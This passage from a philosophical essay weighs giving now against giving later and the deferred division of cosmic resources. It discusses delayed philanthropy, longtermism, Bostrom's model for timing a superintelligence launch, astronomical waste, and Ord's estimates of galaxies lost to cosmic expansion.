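3. The real cost of saving a life through aid will fall.
4. Donors can make their money grow in real terms.
5. Delay would often benefit the donor.

The first two premises, together with either the third or the fourth, make a case for delay. $100 will save more people later than it does today, either because vaccines will have become cheaper or because the $100 will have grown. If those later lives count as much as present ones, giving now saves fewer lives than waiting. The fifth premise adds only that delay can also suit the donor. Moller imagines someone who was going to give away a million dollars but buys a mansion with it, lives there for thirty years, and leaves the proceeds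 of its sale to charity.

The argument applies even to people who reject a duty to maximise the good. Someone who thinks morality requires only a fixed donation to strangers still has reason to give it where it will help most. Moller says that to resist this conclusion, they would need a special relationship to present strangers that they do not have to future ones. The arguments from kinship and community for favouring earlier people would show that there is such a relationship, if they succeed.

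Moller defends the second premise against the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who hoped to end most preventable deaths in poor countries within a few decades. Critics replied that $2.3 trillion of aid over fifty years had made no significant difference. Twenty years later, the need remains. Founders Pledge's *Aid isn’t dead—it just needs to get smarter* reports that hundreds of thousands of people have died since the United States dismantled USAID, its aid agency, and that some estimates put the toll over the next decade in the millions.

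If waiting another year is always better, it is hard to see when anyone should give. Landesman (1995), in *When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?*, describes this as a dilemma for altruists who want to do the most good, because every option is followed by a better one. Moller replies that easily preventable deaths will probably end within a few centuries, and that nobody can rely on a trust to pay out after a thousand years. A donor may also dislike risk, and prefer saving 100 people for certain to a 50% chance of saving 201. But Moller grants that the argument might imply indefinite delay.

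Followers of the present-claims view reject the first premise. They can accept that future lives count as much as present ones, but they deny that preventing a later death makes up for allowing one now. Moller suspects that much of the resistance to his argument comes from a similar feeling that the needs of people dying now are more urgent. He warns that anyone who acts on this feeling will struggle to explain why we should save scarce resources for later generations. He also compares delay to leaving one drowning man to rescue two others down the road, which often seems permissible. A follower of the present-claims view could reply that the three men are in danger at the same time, unlike a famine victim today and someone whose parents have not been born.

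Followers of the least-suffering view accept the first premise, so to defend giving now, they must dispute the second, third or fourth. They can also point out that saving people today makes the next generation healthier and richer. Moller replies that this only makes delay more harmful, and that the gains from waiting might still outweigh the harm.

The empirical premises look much weaker for a reserve of stars than for money. People will need aid for decades, but a society that could settle the galaxy would presumably have ended malnutrition long before year 1,000. A star in escrow also earns no interest. Better technology might let each star relieve more suffering, but only if suffering remains. Time-neutrality therefore does little to justify the later tranches as a way of helping the badly off.

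### A wait that helps none of the original patients

*When Does Charity Do the Most Good?* (2016) describes a fund of $100 million and a $100 treatment that relieves one patient's symptoms for a year. The fund could treat a million people now. If it grew at 3% a year instead, it could treat 1,030,000 people next year, or about four million in 47 years. But if the illness kills everyone who has it within thirty years, and new patients keep appearing, those four million will include none of the people who could have been treated now.

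| View | Treat patients now | Wait 47 years |
|---|---|---|
| Least-suffering view | 1 million years of relief | 4 million years of relief |
| View that discounts at 1% a year | 1 million | Worth 2.5 million today |
| Present-claims view | 1 million | 0 |

The discounter would wait, because the fund grows faster than they discount future benefits. At a discount rate of 3%, they would be almost indifferent between waiting and spending now. A follower of the present-claims view would not wait at any rate of growth, since a fund that could treat four billion people in 47 years would still treat none of those who are ill today. *The Philanthropist's Paradox* reaches a similar result for donors who judge outcomes only by how they affect people alive now. If money doubles about every fifty years, it can do sixteen times as much good after two centuries, but these donors would count none of that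 good because everyone alive now would be dead.

### The figures for giving now and giving later

The economist Philip Trammell originated the idea of "patient philanthropy", investing money for a long time before giving it away. In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) considers $10 billion that grows at 7% a year to $8.68 trillion after a century. Bouchard argues that a donor attracted by this growth could give the money to poor people now and let them invest it in the same fund. If they would rather spend it on food or shelter, that probably does them more good.

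Bouchard also argues that saving a life could cost more in the future. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that its top charities save a life for $3,000 to $5,500, so $10 billion would save at least 1,818,000 lives now. If the poorest countries in a century are as rich as the United States is today, and saving a life there costs $7.5 million, the $8.68 trillion would save 1,157,000 lives, 36% fewer.

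*A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* reaches the opposite conclusion by looking at gifts of cash. It assumes that a gift of *s* to someone with yearly consumption *y* brings a benefit of ln(1 + *s*/*y*), so the same sum helps a poor person more. If the fund grows at rate *r* and the recipients' consumption at rate *g*, the benefit of giving after *t* years is

ln(1 + (*s*/*y*) × [(1 + *r*)/(1 + *g*)]^*t*)

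This keeps rising as long as *r* exceeds *g*. The essay puts the real return on shares at 5.2% a year over the past 125 years. Income at the world's 10th percentile grew by 2.62% a year over the past 35 years.

Much of the disagreement depends on how fast the cost of saving a life will rise. An increase from $5,500 to $7.5 million in a century is about 7.5% a year, slightly above Bouchard's 7% return, so giving now saves more lives. If the cost rose by only 2.62% a year, in line with the incomes of the poorest, it would reach about $73,000. Even at the lower return of 5.2%, the fund would then save nearly 22 million lives, twelve times as many as it could today. Neither growth rate is a reliable forecast for a century.

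Readers also pointed out that a 1% yearly risk of losing the money would cut the effective return from 5.2% to 4.2%. If extra money loses its value to recipients faster than the logarithmic formula implies, the model yields a best date to give rather than implying that longer delay is always better. One reader defended giving now by citing trials of cash transfers in which a durable tin roof returned at least 19% a year. Another answered that such gains fade from one generation to the next. Trammell replied to Bouchard that donors should do what is best for people and their descendants, which can require more patience than the recipients would choose. He added that his argument does not imply that waiting exactly a century is better than giving now.

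Only time-neutral donors need to settle this dispute. Someone who holds the present-claims view has the same reason to give now whether the fund would save one million or 22 million people in 2126.

### Whether duties to the far future come first

In these calculations the money eventually reaches people who are badly off. In *Moral demands and the far future*, Mogensen argues that utilitarianism seems to direct it towards reducing the risk of extinction instead. If the Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, there could be about 10^16 future lives. On the total view, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be as good as saving a hundred million people, a calculation Mogensen takes from Nick Bostrom. Critics often complain that utilitarianism would make the rich give nearly everything to the poor. Mogensen thinks they misunderstand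 what it demands in practice, because duties to the far future would take priority over duties to people who are badly off today.

The conclusion does not depend on creating happy lives being valuable. Mogensen also considers the view that adding a good life makes an outcome neither better nor worse, while adding a life not worth living makes it worse. Infantile Tay-Sachs disease, which is fatal in early childhood, affects one newborn in 320,000 in the United States. At that rate, there would be more than 30 billion cases among 10^16 future people. Someone who wants to minimize suffering might therefore forgo helping a sick child today to make the disease very slightly rarer forever. Mogensen leaves open whether we can influence the far future reliably enough to act on such calculations.

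Hupfer's *Bednets versus Rocket Ships* turns this result into an objection to longtermism, the view that concern for the long-term future is a moral imperative. It uses estimates by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, on which $100 spent on bednets against malaria saves 0.025 lives. The same amount yields about 300,000 additional lives if spent on deflecting asteroids, and a trillion if spent on preventing an AI takeover. With a gap that large, spending on the long-term future always takes priority over relieving present suffering.

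Longtermists may reply that they would never cause serious harm in the near term. Hupfer answers that one choice in favour of the future may be harmless, but a long series of them can leave poor countries much worse off. Longtermists who rule out such harm absolutely have to give up putting the future first, and if they allow high stakes to override the rule, trillions of possible lives will always override it. Hupfer concludes that they must either accept the neglect of people in need today or find a new principle that protects those people and keeps the theory's basic tenets. Hupfer rejects several candidates for that principle.

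This is a serious problem for a longtermist who controls all the resources, but less so when several views divide them. Longtermists do not need their own principle favouring people alive today if they can agree to give another view a share and let its followers spend it. Hupfer's argument suggests that the share should be guaranteed in advance, because a longtermist trustee who weighed each request separately would have a reason to refuse every one.

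### Animals that cannot wait

Suffering-focused views usually cover animals, and for animals the difference between meeting present claims and minimizing suffering is especially large. Vinding's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* gives figures of tens of billions of chickens and turkeys in factory farming, and more than a trillion fish each year. Mogensen cites older figures from economists for the United States, which slaughters around 115 million pigs a year and keeps 340 million laying hens. These economists conjecture that caged hens and nearly all the pigs have lives not worth living.

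These animals' claims lapse sooner than human claims. Farmers usually slaughter chickens raised for meat within about two months of hatching, so almost none of those alive at the start of a one-year delay would survive to its end. At the rate Mogensen cites, Americans would slaughter 11.5 billion pigs before the second tranche arrived. A person who expects to die before a release date can object to it or try to sell a claim, but animals depend on human followers to do either for them.

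Yet the least-suffering view may give more reason to wait when the sufferers are animals than when they are people. A reader of Bouchard's post imagines a donor who wants to free dogs from shelters. The dogs cannot invest the money, and the reader sees no reason to think that the cost of rescuing a dog will rise nearly as fast as investments grow. The reader also imagines a donor with $1 million for a kind of animal that hardly anyone cares about. The money might achieve little now, but after fifty years at 7% it would be $29.4 million, perhaps enough to establish a lasting field of research. If settlers who left today would take factory farming with them, and people gave it up during a delay, the delay could spare far more animals than are now alive.

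### Whether distant resources matter to those suffering now

Like discounters, people and animals suffering today lose almost nothing from a scheme that withholds only distant resources. What could help them is money, medicine and the work of advanced AI on Earth, and perhaps energy and materials from the solar system. A scheme harms them if it also withholds these nearer resources, for instance by putting the entire space economy in escrow or by suspending other large projects until the period of reflection is over.

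The size of the harm depends on how much of the resources relief would require. Suppose that ending all the present suffering that resources can end would take 1% of the resources usable in year 0, and that ten views have equal shares. Without a schedule, the present-claims view would receive 10% at once, ten times the amount required. If the schedule releases a tenth of each share immediately, the view gets 1%, which is just enough. It loses nothing, even though the other nine tenths of its share arrives after the people now suffering have died.

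With twenty views, the first instalment would be only 0.5%, and half the suffering would continue. The full share of 5% would have been more than enough to relieve all of it, so the schedule halves what the view could have achieved. The 90% loss on the ten-tranche schedule is the worst case, which applies when the view could have used its whole share on present suffering.

Which tenth is released first also matters. If the schedule starts with the nearest resources, everything in the solar system is available immediately. If it releases a tenth of every region, nine tenths of the solar system stays unavailable for at least a century, and that delay seems unlikely to help anyone think about how to divide the galaxies.

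Laws and good substitutes for meat may matter more for farmed animals than even nearby resources, since most of these animals' suffering would end if people stopped farming them as they do now. Deferral would hurt them mainly if the agreement to defer also froze new legislation or drew money and attention away from their cause.

Followers of the least-suffering view would worry most about distant resources, because suffering could grow to an enormous scale there. Like followers of the present-claims view, they could support a scheme that releases whatever can help now and holds back the rest. But they would still care about the terms on which the remaining resources were eventually released, and might prefer that some of them never be released.

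## Views that count only people who already exist

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone. The version discussed here counts only the people who are alive when a scheme begins. Its followers don't need to have a pure time preference, so they can value a benefit in year 1,000 as much as one today, as long as it goes to one of those people. Waiting can still make an outcome much worse on this view, because the group's members keep dying and nobody can join it.

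Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the number of deaths worldwide at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. About 186 million people would therefore die during a three-year delay, even though three years is a tiny fraction of a ten-billion-year schedule. That figure includes babies born after the delay begins, whom this view does not count, and no scheme could save all the others.

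Followers of the present-claims view want relief for people who are suffering now. Under views that count everyone who already exists, and only them, a healthy twenty-year-old counts just as much as someone who is suffering, and might gain centuries of life from the right medicine.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

Bostrom asks when people should launch superintelligence, rather than how they should divide resources. Launching it might kill everyone but might also cure ageing, so he compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. The aim in his calculation is to maximise the expected remaining years of life of people now alive, and he deliberately leaves out future generations.

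He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). If the launch goes well, everyone's yearly chance of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, and people live another 1,400 years on average. If the only options are to launch now or never, launching gives the longer life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true when *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the cut-off would be 33%.

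In the next version people can wait while research makes the launch safer. Let *m*₀ = 1/40 be the yearly death rate before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 the rate after a successful one. The risk that the launch kills everyone starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r*. If the launch happens in year *t*, the expected remaining years of life are

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

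The first term covers the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until then by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best date is

*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or immediately, if this comes out below zero. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives results for many combinations of risk and progress. The table below takes the case in which research cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year.

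| Version of the model | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | No wait | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Also, life after launch is twice as good | No wait | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Also, people are averse to risk | No wait | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

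Both very fast and very slow research favour an early launch. If research halves the risk every year, even an initial risk of 80% justifies a wait of only 4.6 years, because the work is soon done. If research cuts the risk by just 1% a year, people facing a 50% risk should launch at once, because another year would lower the risk by only half a percentage point, while 2.5% of them would die in that time. Long waits are justified between these extremes, when the initial risk is very high and research lowers it slowly but enough to outweigh the deaths during the wait.

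Discounting lengthens the wait, even though discounters lose so much on the ten-tranche schedule, because a launch puts people's next few decades at risk, while most of the years they could gain are centuries away. With a 50% risk and no safety progress, in the basic model it is best to launch immediately without discounting, but never to launch with a 3% discount rate. The effect reverses if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, because an impatient person then has a reason to want the improvement soon.

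Risk aversion also favours waiting. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately, even with $10,000 added. The degree of risk aversion in the last row comes from research on how people value extra years of life and changes the results only modestly.

Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after researchers have a finished system to study. He therefore favours moving quickly until people can build superintelligence, then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. He adds that the analysis alone does not support any particular policy, since a badly run pause could drive the work into secret or military programmes, or become a permanent ban.

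In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom nevertheless reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, and on Bostrom's account older people like him should generally prefer an earlier launch, but he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

Assuming a constant death rate of 1 in 40 makes short waits look more harmful than they are. That rate gives the right average lifespan, but it would mean about 205 million deaths next year among the world's 8.2 billion people, more than three times the actual number. Real death rates are low for most people now and rise steeply as they age. Correcting for this leaves the general pattern intact but can make the best wait much longer. For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, using the actual death rate of about 0.76% in the same formula gives a wait of 11 years instead of eight months.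 The true answer is a little under 11 years, because the group's death rate would climb during the wait.

### What carries over to dividing resources

As in Bostrom's model, waiting does harm under any scheme that delays something people need to stay alive, but the model's reason for waiting mostly doesn't apply. In the model, people wait because the launch might kill them and research makes that less likely. Giving someone the title to a galaxy involves no comparable danger, and thinking longer about how to divide galaxies doesn't make anyone now alive safer, unless it prevents a war over them. The waiting times in the table therefore can't be used to decide when to release a tranche.

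Discounting also works differently, because a tranche does not put anyone's next few decades at risk. A discount rate therefore gives people no reason to want the tranche delayed.

The 1,400 years come from medicine that people could develop and use on Earth, without resources from other stars. A scheme that locks up only distant galaxies would therefore not be responsible for 62 million deaths a year. Those deaths are relevant to a scheme that delays superintelligence itself, as the AI Futures Project's Plan A would do until 2040. Even then, the delay would be responsible for only some of them, because new treatments take time to reach people and will not save everyone.

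### Whether existing people want more than a long life

The usual argument for delaying AI appeals to future generations. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. One opponent of a pause replies that this argument depends on non-utilitarian assumptions. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nothing of value behind, but AIs that replaced humanity might build a civilisation of minds whose lives went well. According to this reply, a strict utilitarian should not care which species those minds belong to, and anyone who regards the replacement of humanity as the loss of nearly all future value must be giving special importance to humans.

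The critic accepts that someone could make a utilitarian case for delay by showing that AIs would have no experiences or would cause immense suffering, but thinks that supporters of delay rarely do so. Without that case, the main remaining consideration is the effect on people alive today. Suppose that a ten-year pause cut the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%. At 68 million deaths a year, 680 million people would die during the pause, about 8% of everyone now alive. In return, the pause would reduce each living person's risk from extinction by one percentage point. The 8% figure is an upper limit on the share who would die because of the pause, since it assumes that AI could have prevented all those deaths.

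Some people who have answered the critic doubt that AIs would have experiences worth having, or expect humans to share far more of their values with their own descendants than with AIs. The critic responds that nobody knows how good an AI civilisation would be, and that this uncertainty supports haste as much as delay. That seems wrong if people can use the delay to find out. Humanity could still hand over the future later if AIs turned out to deserve it, but could hardly take it back if handing it over proved to be a mistake.

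Another answer is that existing people want humanity to continue. The critic concludes that this wish is weak, since most people save little for anyone beyond their own children. But one household's savings make almost no difference to whether humanity survives, so a person could care a great deal about humanity's survival and still spend the money on a holiday.

Readers of Bostrom's 2026 paper raised a similar objection, that adding up years of life leaves out other things existing people want. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom suggests that a grandmother might accept a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have more time to wait, while the grandchildren might want an earlier one for her sake. He thinks these concerns may roughly cancel out. That addresses relatives who are alive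 at the same time, but not a wish for grandchildren who have not been born, or for humanity to continue.

Even a modest concern for later generations changes the results. One reader proposed assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for all later generations. In the basic model, where the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, they would then accept a wait of almost eleven years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would fall from about 1,120 years to 1,010, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 6%.

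The same concern makes a release schedule easier to accept. Someone who values a benefit to later people at a fifth of a benefit to people now alive would keep about 28% of their share's value on the ten-tranche schedule, even if everybody now alive died before the second tranche. Someone who gave later people no weight would keep 10%. The charge of favouring one's own species is weak here, because the reason for deferring the division is to use resources well, and people might conclude on reflection that some of those resources should go to AIs.

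### Whether medicine arrives during the wait

How much this view loses depends mainly on what its people have while they wait. In the loss calculation, the weight *w*(*t*) is the fraction of the original group still alive in year *t*. This assumes that each person values their share in proportion to its size, and that a dead person's share goes to someone the view does not count. The last two columns use the two readings of the schedule.

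| Average remaining life | Alive in year 100 | Alive in year 1,000 | Kept, tenfold dates | Kept, one tranche per millennium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 8% | Almost 0% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| 1,400 years | 93% | 49% | 24.2% | 28.9% |
| 1 million years | 99.99% | 99.9% | 52.6% | 99.6% |

The 8% in the first row also results from the assumed constant death rate. In reality, hardly anyone now alive would reach year 100 without better medicine.

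With the treatments Bostrom assumes, nearly everyone would live to see the second tranche and about half would live to see the third, but they would still miss most of the schedule. To collect most of their share, they would need the far longer lives he mentions as possible if people could copy their minds into computers and keep backups.

These percentages probably exaggerate what people with good medicine would lose. Eight billion people who were healthy, rich and likely to live for centuries would hardly be ten times better off with ten times as many stars. A small early release might give them nearly everything they could use in their own lives, in which case they would lose little by deferring the rest.

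Deferral is much worse for people who already exist if the scheme also withholds what would keep them alive. They would then live another 40 years on average instead of 1,400, a loss of 97% that no later tranche could make up for. A ban on advanced AI might have this effect, as might an escrow that held back the energy and computing power needed for medical research.

Bostrom gives an example of how much less risky waiting could become. If people were confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence, they could postpone its launch for fifty years and face a lower risk of death than they would over ten years at today's rates. The designers of a release schedule could take the same approach by providing medicine first and only then asking people to wait for resources from space.

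The treatments would also have to reach everyone. If only half the group received them, the view would keep about 17.5% on the tenfold schedule, but that is an average, and half the people would have lost almost everything. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. They are also the most likely to die if a scheme delays new treatments or makes them scarce.

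### Who can complain for people who died waiting

Everyone in the group is alive in year 0 and can object then. By year 100, if medicine has not improved, almost all of them will have died. The view may still have followers, but they will count the people who exist in their own time. They may regret the earlier deaths, but they cannot use the second tranche to benefit the dead.

The people with the strongest objection are therefore the least likely to be present when anyone reconsiders the dates. Bostrom describes a similar danger for the launch of superintelligence. If the people who decide are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting, each new group can postpone the launch again. A fair procedure would need to give old and seriously ill people a say at the start, and perhaps appoint someone to defend the terms they agreed to once they have died.

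Heirs could also complain, if they have something to inherit. In the earlier example, a father leaves money in trust for his two daughters. If he has already assigned each of them half and one dies before the trust pays out, her half can pass to her children. If a family council has yet to divide the money, her children have to ask it for a share of their own. Deferring only the delivery of resources can likewise give people a claim to leave to their heirs, whereas deferring the division cannot. The rules must also explicitly make the claim inheritable, because a trust can require a beneficiary to be alive on the date of payment.

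Whether inheritance makes up for the loss depends on who inherits. If a woman leaves her claim to a son who was alive in year 0, and he lives to collect it, the benefit still goes to someone the view counts. If it goes to a great-granddaughter born in year 80, the strict version of the view gives that benefit no weight. But the woman may have wanted her great-granddaughter to have it, and people who think that fulfilling someone's wishes makes her life go better, even after her death, can say that the inheritance was good for the woman. So the reply that existing people care about their children also supports letting existing people pass on their shares.

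Another rule would divide a dead person's portion among the surviving members of the original group. By the proportional measure, the view would then lose nothing until the last member died, because the same stars would do the same total good for fewer people. But each survivor would gain from the deaths of the others, and those who died would get nothing. A follower of the view who thinks that every person has a separate claim could hardly accept the survivors' gains as compensation for what the dead lost.

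Inheritance becomes less useful for later tranches. A claim on the second tranche would pass through three or four generations, so a court could probably still find the heirs. By year 1,000, more than thirty generations would have passed, and most family lines would have died out or mixed with nearly all the others. Dividing a tranche among the descendants of people alive in year 0 would then be much the same as dividing it among everyone.

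## Views that value creating happy lives early

Views that count only people already alive give no weight to the happy lives that space could hold later. On the total view, those lives are most of what is at stake, and its time-neutral version counts them equally in any century. Deferral can still mean fewer such lives, because stars burn and galaxies drift out of reach while people wait, leaving fewer resources to support them. The table of discount rates shows a view with a 0% rate keeping everything, but it does not include these physical losses.

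### How many lives a century of delay costs

In 2003 Bostrom put numbers on this loss, which he called "astronomical waste". He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and assumed that it contains 10^13 stars. Computers built around a star might perform 10^42 operations a second, while a human brain performs perhaps 10^17. If simulating a person takes little more than simulating their brain, the number of people who could live there at the same time is

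10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38

If each life lasts about a century, every century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives, or roughly 10^29 fewer for each second of delay. For readers who doubt that computers can host minds, Bostrom also gave an estimate based on ten billion biological people around each star, and the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

Bostrom concluded that followers of the total view should care far more about safety than about how fast humanity settles space. Galaxies last for billions of years, but people's actions now are unlikely to change the date of settlement by more than decades. If the resources stay useful for a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of their value, so it is worth accepting if it cuts the risk of losing everything by one percentage point. Because galaxies last longer than a billion years, he put the acceptable delay at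 over ten million years.

His argument also covers disasters that leave people alive but permanently ruin their prospects. A hasty division that committed most galaxies to worthless uses would be such a disaster, so the argument can support deferring the division as well as preventing extinction.

The 10^38 lives depend on starlight that shines whether or not anyone captures it. But Ord (2021) notes in *The Edges of Our Universe* that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass. If people learned to capture that energy, a star that had burned unused for its whole life could still supply more than fifty times the energy it had radiated. A century of delay would lose the same number of lives as before, but they would be a much smaller share of all the lives the star could support. Long delays are far worse if people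 can only ever use starlight. The Sun has about five billion years left, though the smallest stars will burn for trillions.

### The same loss as a fraction

The expansion of space causes a different loss by carrying distant galaxies beyond the reach of anything sent from here. The region that people can still influence, which Ord calls the affectable universe, extends 16.5 billion light-years in every direction and contains about 20 billion galaxies. Its radius shrinks by about one light-year a year, measured against the galaxies in it. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the region loses about 3 parts in 16.5 billion of its volume each year, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion.

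Waiting loses about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second. A thousand-year wait would lose about 3,000 galaxies, which could have held at least 10^24 people at a time on Bostrom's assumption of ten billion per star. Those galaxies are only one five-millionth of the total.

Ord thinks the fraction should guide decisions, and in *The Precipice* (2020) he used it to argue against a "grand strategy of haste", because the benefits of waiting are also proportional to the total. If a year's delay improves what people do with every galaxy by more than one part in 5 billion, the gain outweighs the loss. Better spacecraft could make up for much longer delays. Raising their top speed from 50% to 51% of the speed of light would extend their reach by 2% in every direction and bring about 6% more galaxies within range, enough to offset nearly 300 million years of waiting.

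If the wait improves nothing, people would give up 3,000 galaxies for no reason, even if that is a small fraction of those available. But someone who holds the total view would accept a thousand-year wait if they expected even a very small improvement from it.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has suggested a larger loss. In an online discussion of how people might deliberate without having to race one another, he estimated that each year of delay loses about a billionth of the value of the future. He offered this rough figure in passing, but it matches Bostrom's reasoning if resources stay useful for a billion years. At that rate, waiting a thousand years loses about a millionth of the value.

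Either loss is tiny compared with even a small risk of extinction. If people confined to the solar system had a one-in-a-million chance of dying out each year, the risk over a thousand years would reduce the expected value of the future by 0.1%, a thousand times Christiano's figure for the loss from delay itself. Ord points out that a civilisation spread over many planets and stars would be harder to destroy. People who hold a total view therefore have more reason to worry about a moratorium that keeps everyone in the solar system than about a schedule that lets some people leave early.

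### Physical losses on the ten-tranche schedule

A loss of a billionth a year has little effect on the early tranches. If the loss compounds, the fraction of a tranche's value left after *t* years is e^(−*t*/1,000,000,000). The table compares this fraction with Ord's estimates of how many galaxies remain reachable, for a time-neutral view that values resources in proportion to their amount.

| Release date | Left, losing a billionth a year | Left, on Ord's figures |
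|---|---|---|
| Year 0 to year 100,000 (five tranches) | 99.99% or more | 99.99% or more |
| Year 1 million | 99.9% | 99.98% |
| Year 10 million | 99% | 99.8% |
| Year 100 million | 90% | 98% |
| Year 1 billion | 37% | 80% |
| Year 10 billion | Almost 0% | 20% |
| Whole schedule | 83% | 90% |

At Christiano's rate, the tranche due after a billion years loses 63% of its value and the last one loses nearly all of it. These two tranches account for almost all the loss in both columns. If the schedule released them in year 100 million as well, the view would keep 97% at Christiano's rate and 99% on Ord's figures. On the other reading of the schedule, where the last tranche comes in year 8,000, the view loses less than four parts in a million.

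Ord's losses are smaller mainly because his yearly rate is lower. Compounding one part in 5 billion a year gives a loss of 18% after a billion years and 86% after ten billion, close to his estimates of 20% and 80%. His figures depend on the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating. He warns that this is not settled, and without acceleration the limits he describes might not apply.

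The physical losses fall almost entirely on patient views. Someone who discounts at 1% a year still keeps 13.7% of their share's value, because the tranches that shrink were already worth almost nothing to them. This slightly narrows the gap between patient and impatient views, but only by making the patient ones worse off. Some patient people lose nothing. Someone who would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia doesn't need the last galaxies, and a follower of the least-suffering view may be glad that settlers can never reach them.

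The designers could avoid the loss from cosmic expansion without changing any of the dates. The most distant galaxies become unreachable first, so the schedule could release those first and the nearest ones last. On Ord's figures, the nearest fifth of the galaxies would still be reachable after ten billion years, which is more than enough for a final release of one tenth. This order would be disastrous for views on which resources are needed now, unless the solar system were exempt. Exempting it would make almost no difference on the total view, since one planetary system is a negligible part of 20 billion galaxies.

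They could also send guards ahead, such as the AIs that Forethought wants on every probe, to hold each galaxy until its release date. Many of these dates would then delay nobody, because even at the speed of light, ships would need more than 30 billion years to reach the farther half of the galaxies, and the last date would have passed by then.

Guards work better for deferred delivery than for deferred division. If people settle the shares in year 0, guards can carry a list of owners and hand over each galaxy on the right date, even if Earth can no longer contact it. But if an assembly on Earth waits a billion years to divide the galaxies, about a fifth will by then be too far away for the decision ever to reach them. The guards there would have to follow instructions written before the reflection was complete, or decide for themselves.

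### Why someone might want lives early

Someone may want happy lives to be created early because they worry that resources will run down. That worry is consistent with time neutrality, the view that a life in a billion years counts as much as one today, because fewer lives may be possible later.

Another person may think that an early life is worth more in itself. This is pure time preference applied to creating lives, and a time-neutral view has to reject it. People can confuse it with the worry about resources because both make delay look wasteful. But if the reserve stayed in perfect condition for a million years, and the same number of people then lived equally happy lives, the worry about resources would not apply. Someone who still objected to the delay would be discounting the future.

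Population growth suggests a third reason. Early settlers have children, who have children of their own, so a small head start can lead to more and more extra people while there are spare resources. A time-neutral view can accept this reason, because it values the early lives partly for the later ones they lead to. But growth has to stop once people are using all the available resources, which greatly limits what a head start can achieve.

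Suppose that a thousand people settle around a star that can support ten billion, and that their numbers double every fifty years. They reach that limit in about 1,160 years. If another group of a thousand settles around an identical star a thousand years after the first and grows at the same rate, they will number fewer than ten thousand when the first star is full. The gap in population is then enormous, but after another thousand years both stars have ten billion people.

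The first group's lasting advantage is roughly a thousand extra years with ten billion people, equivalent to 100 billion lives of a century each. These lives add to the total if their energy comes from starlight that would otherwise have gone to waste. If it comes from a fixed store of fuel, the first group runs out a thousand years sooner, and both stars support the same total number of lives. Early growth therefore matters mostly because some resources are lost over time.

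There are exceptions, since early settlers might discover something that helps everyone afterwards, or reach galaxies before another civilisation does. Ord and Bostrom assume in their calculations that nobody else is competing for the same space. If aliens are also expanding, humanity could lose many more than three galaxies for each year it waits. On the total view, however, that would not necessarily be a loss, because the aliens' lives might be just as happy.

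### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, argue that a patient civilisation would gain enormously by waiting. They suggest that we may see no aliens because advanced civilisations spread out early to secure matter, then went quiet to wait for the universe to cool. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers.

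Their argument starts from a physical limit on computing. Erasing one bit of information at temperature *T* uses at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2

of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Computers can in principle avoid most erasures, but they still have to correct errors, which requires some. Halving the temperature therefore doubles the number of erasures that a given amount of energy can pay for.

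The radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a minimum temperature about 10^30 times lower. If a happy life takes a fixed amount of computation, the same energy could then support up to 10^30 times as many lives. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the Earth's mass could then power more computation than the whole observable universe could today. Once the temperature stops falling, a civilisation no longer gains by waiting for space to cool, whereas donors who can always do more good by giving next year never reach a point where they should stop waiting.

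Even if the hypothesis is right, it gives little support to the ten-tranche schedule. By the last date, ten billion years from now, the universe will not have quite doubled in size, so the same amount of energy will power less than twice as much computation. By then, 80% of the galaxies will have become unreachable. The large gains come hundreds of billions of years later, and they don't require an escrow, because people who received their whole share in year 0 could secure the galaxies and then wait.

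Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that there is no reason to wait yet. In their view, computation ultimately uses up negentropy, a measure of how far a system is from complete disorder. One bit of negentropy can erase one bit of error at any time, whatever the temperature of space. *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* likewise treats negentropy as the resource that can be turned into years of life.

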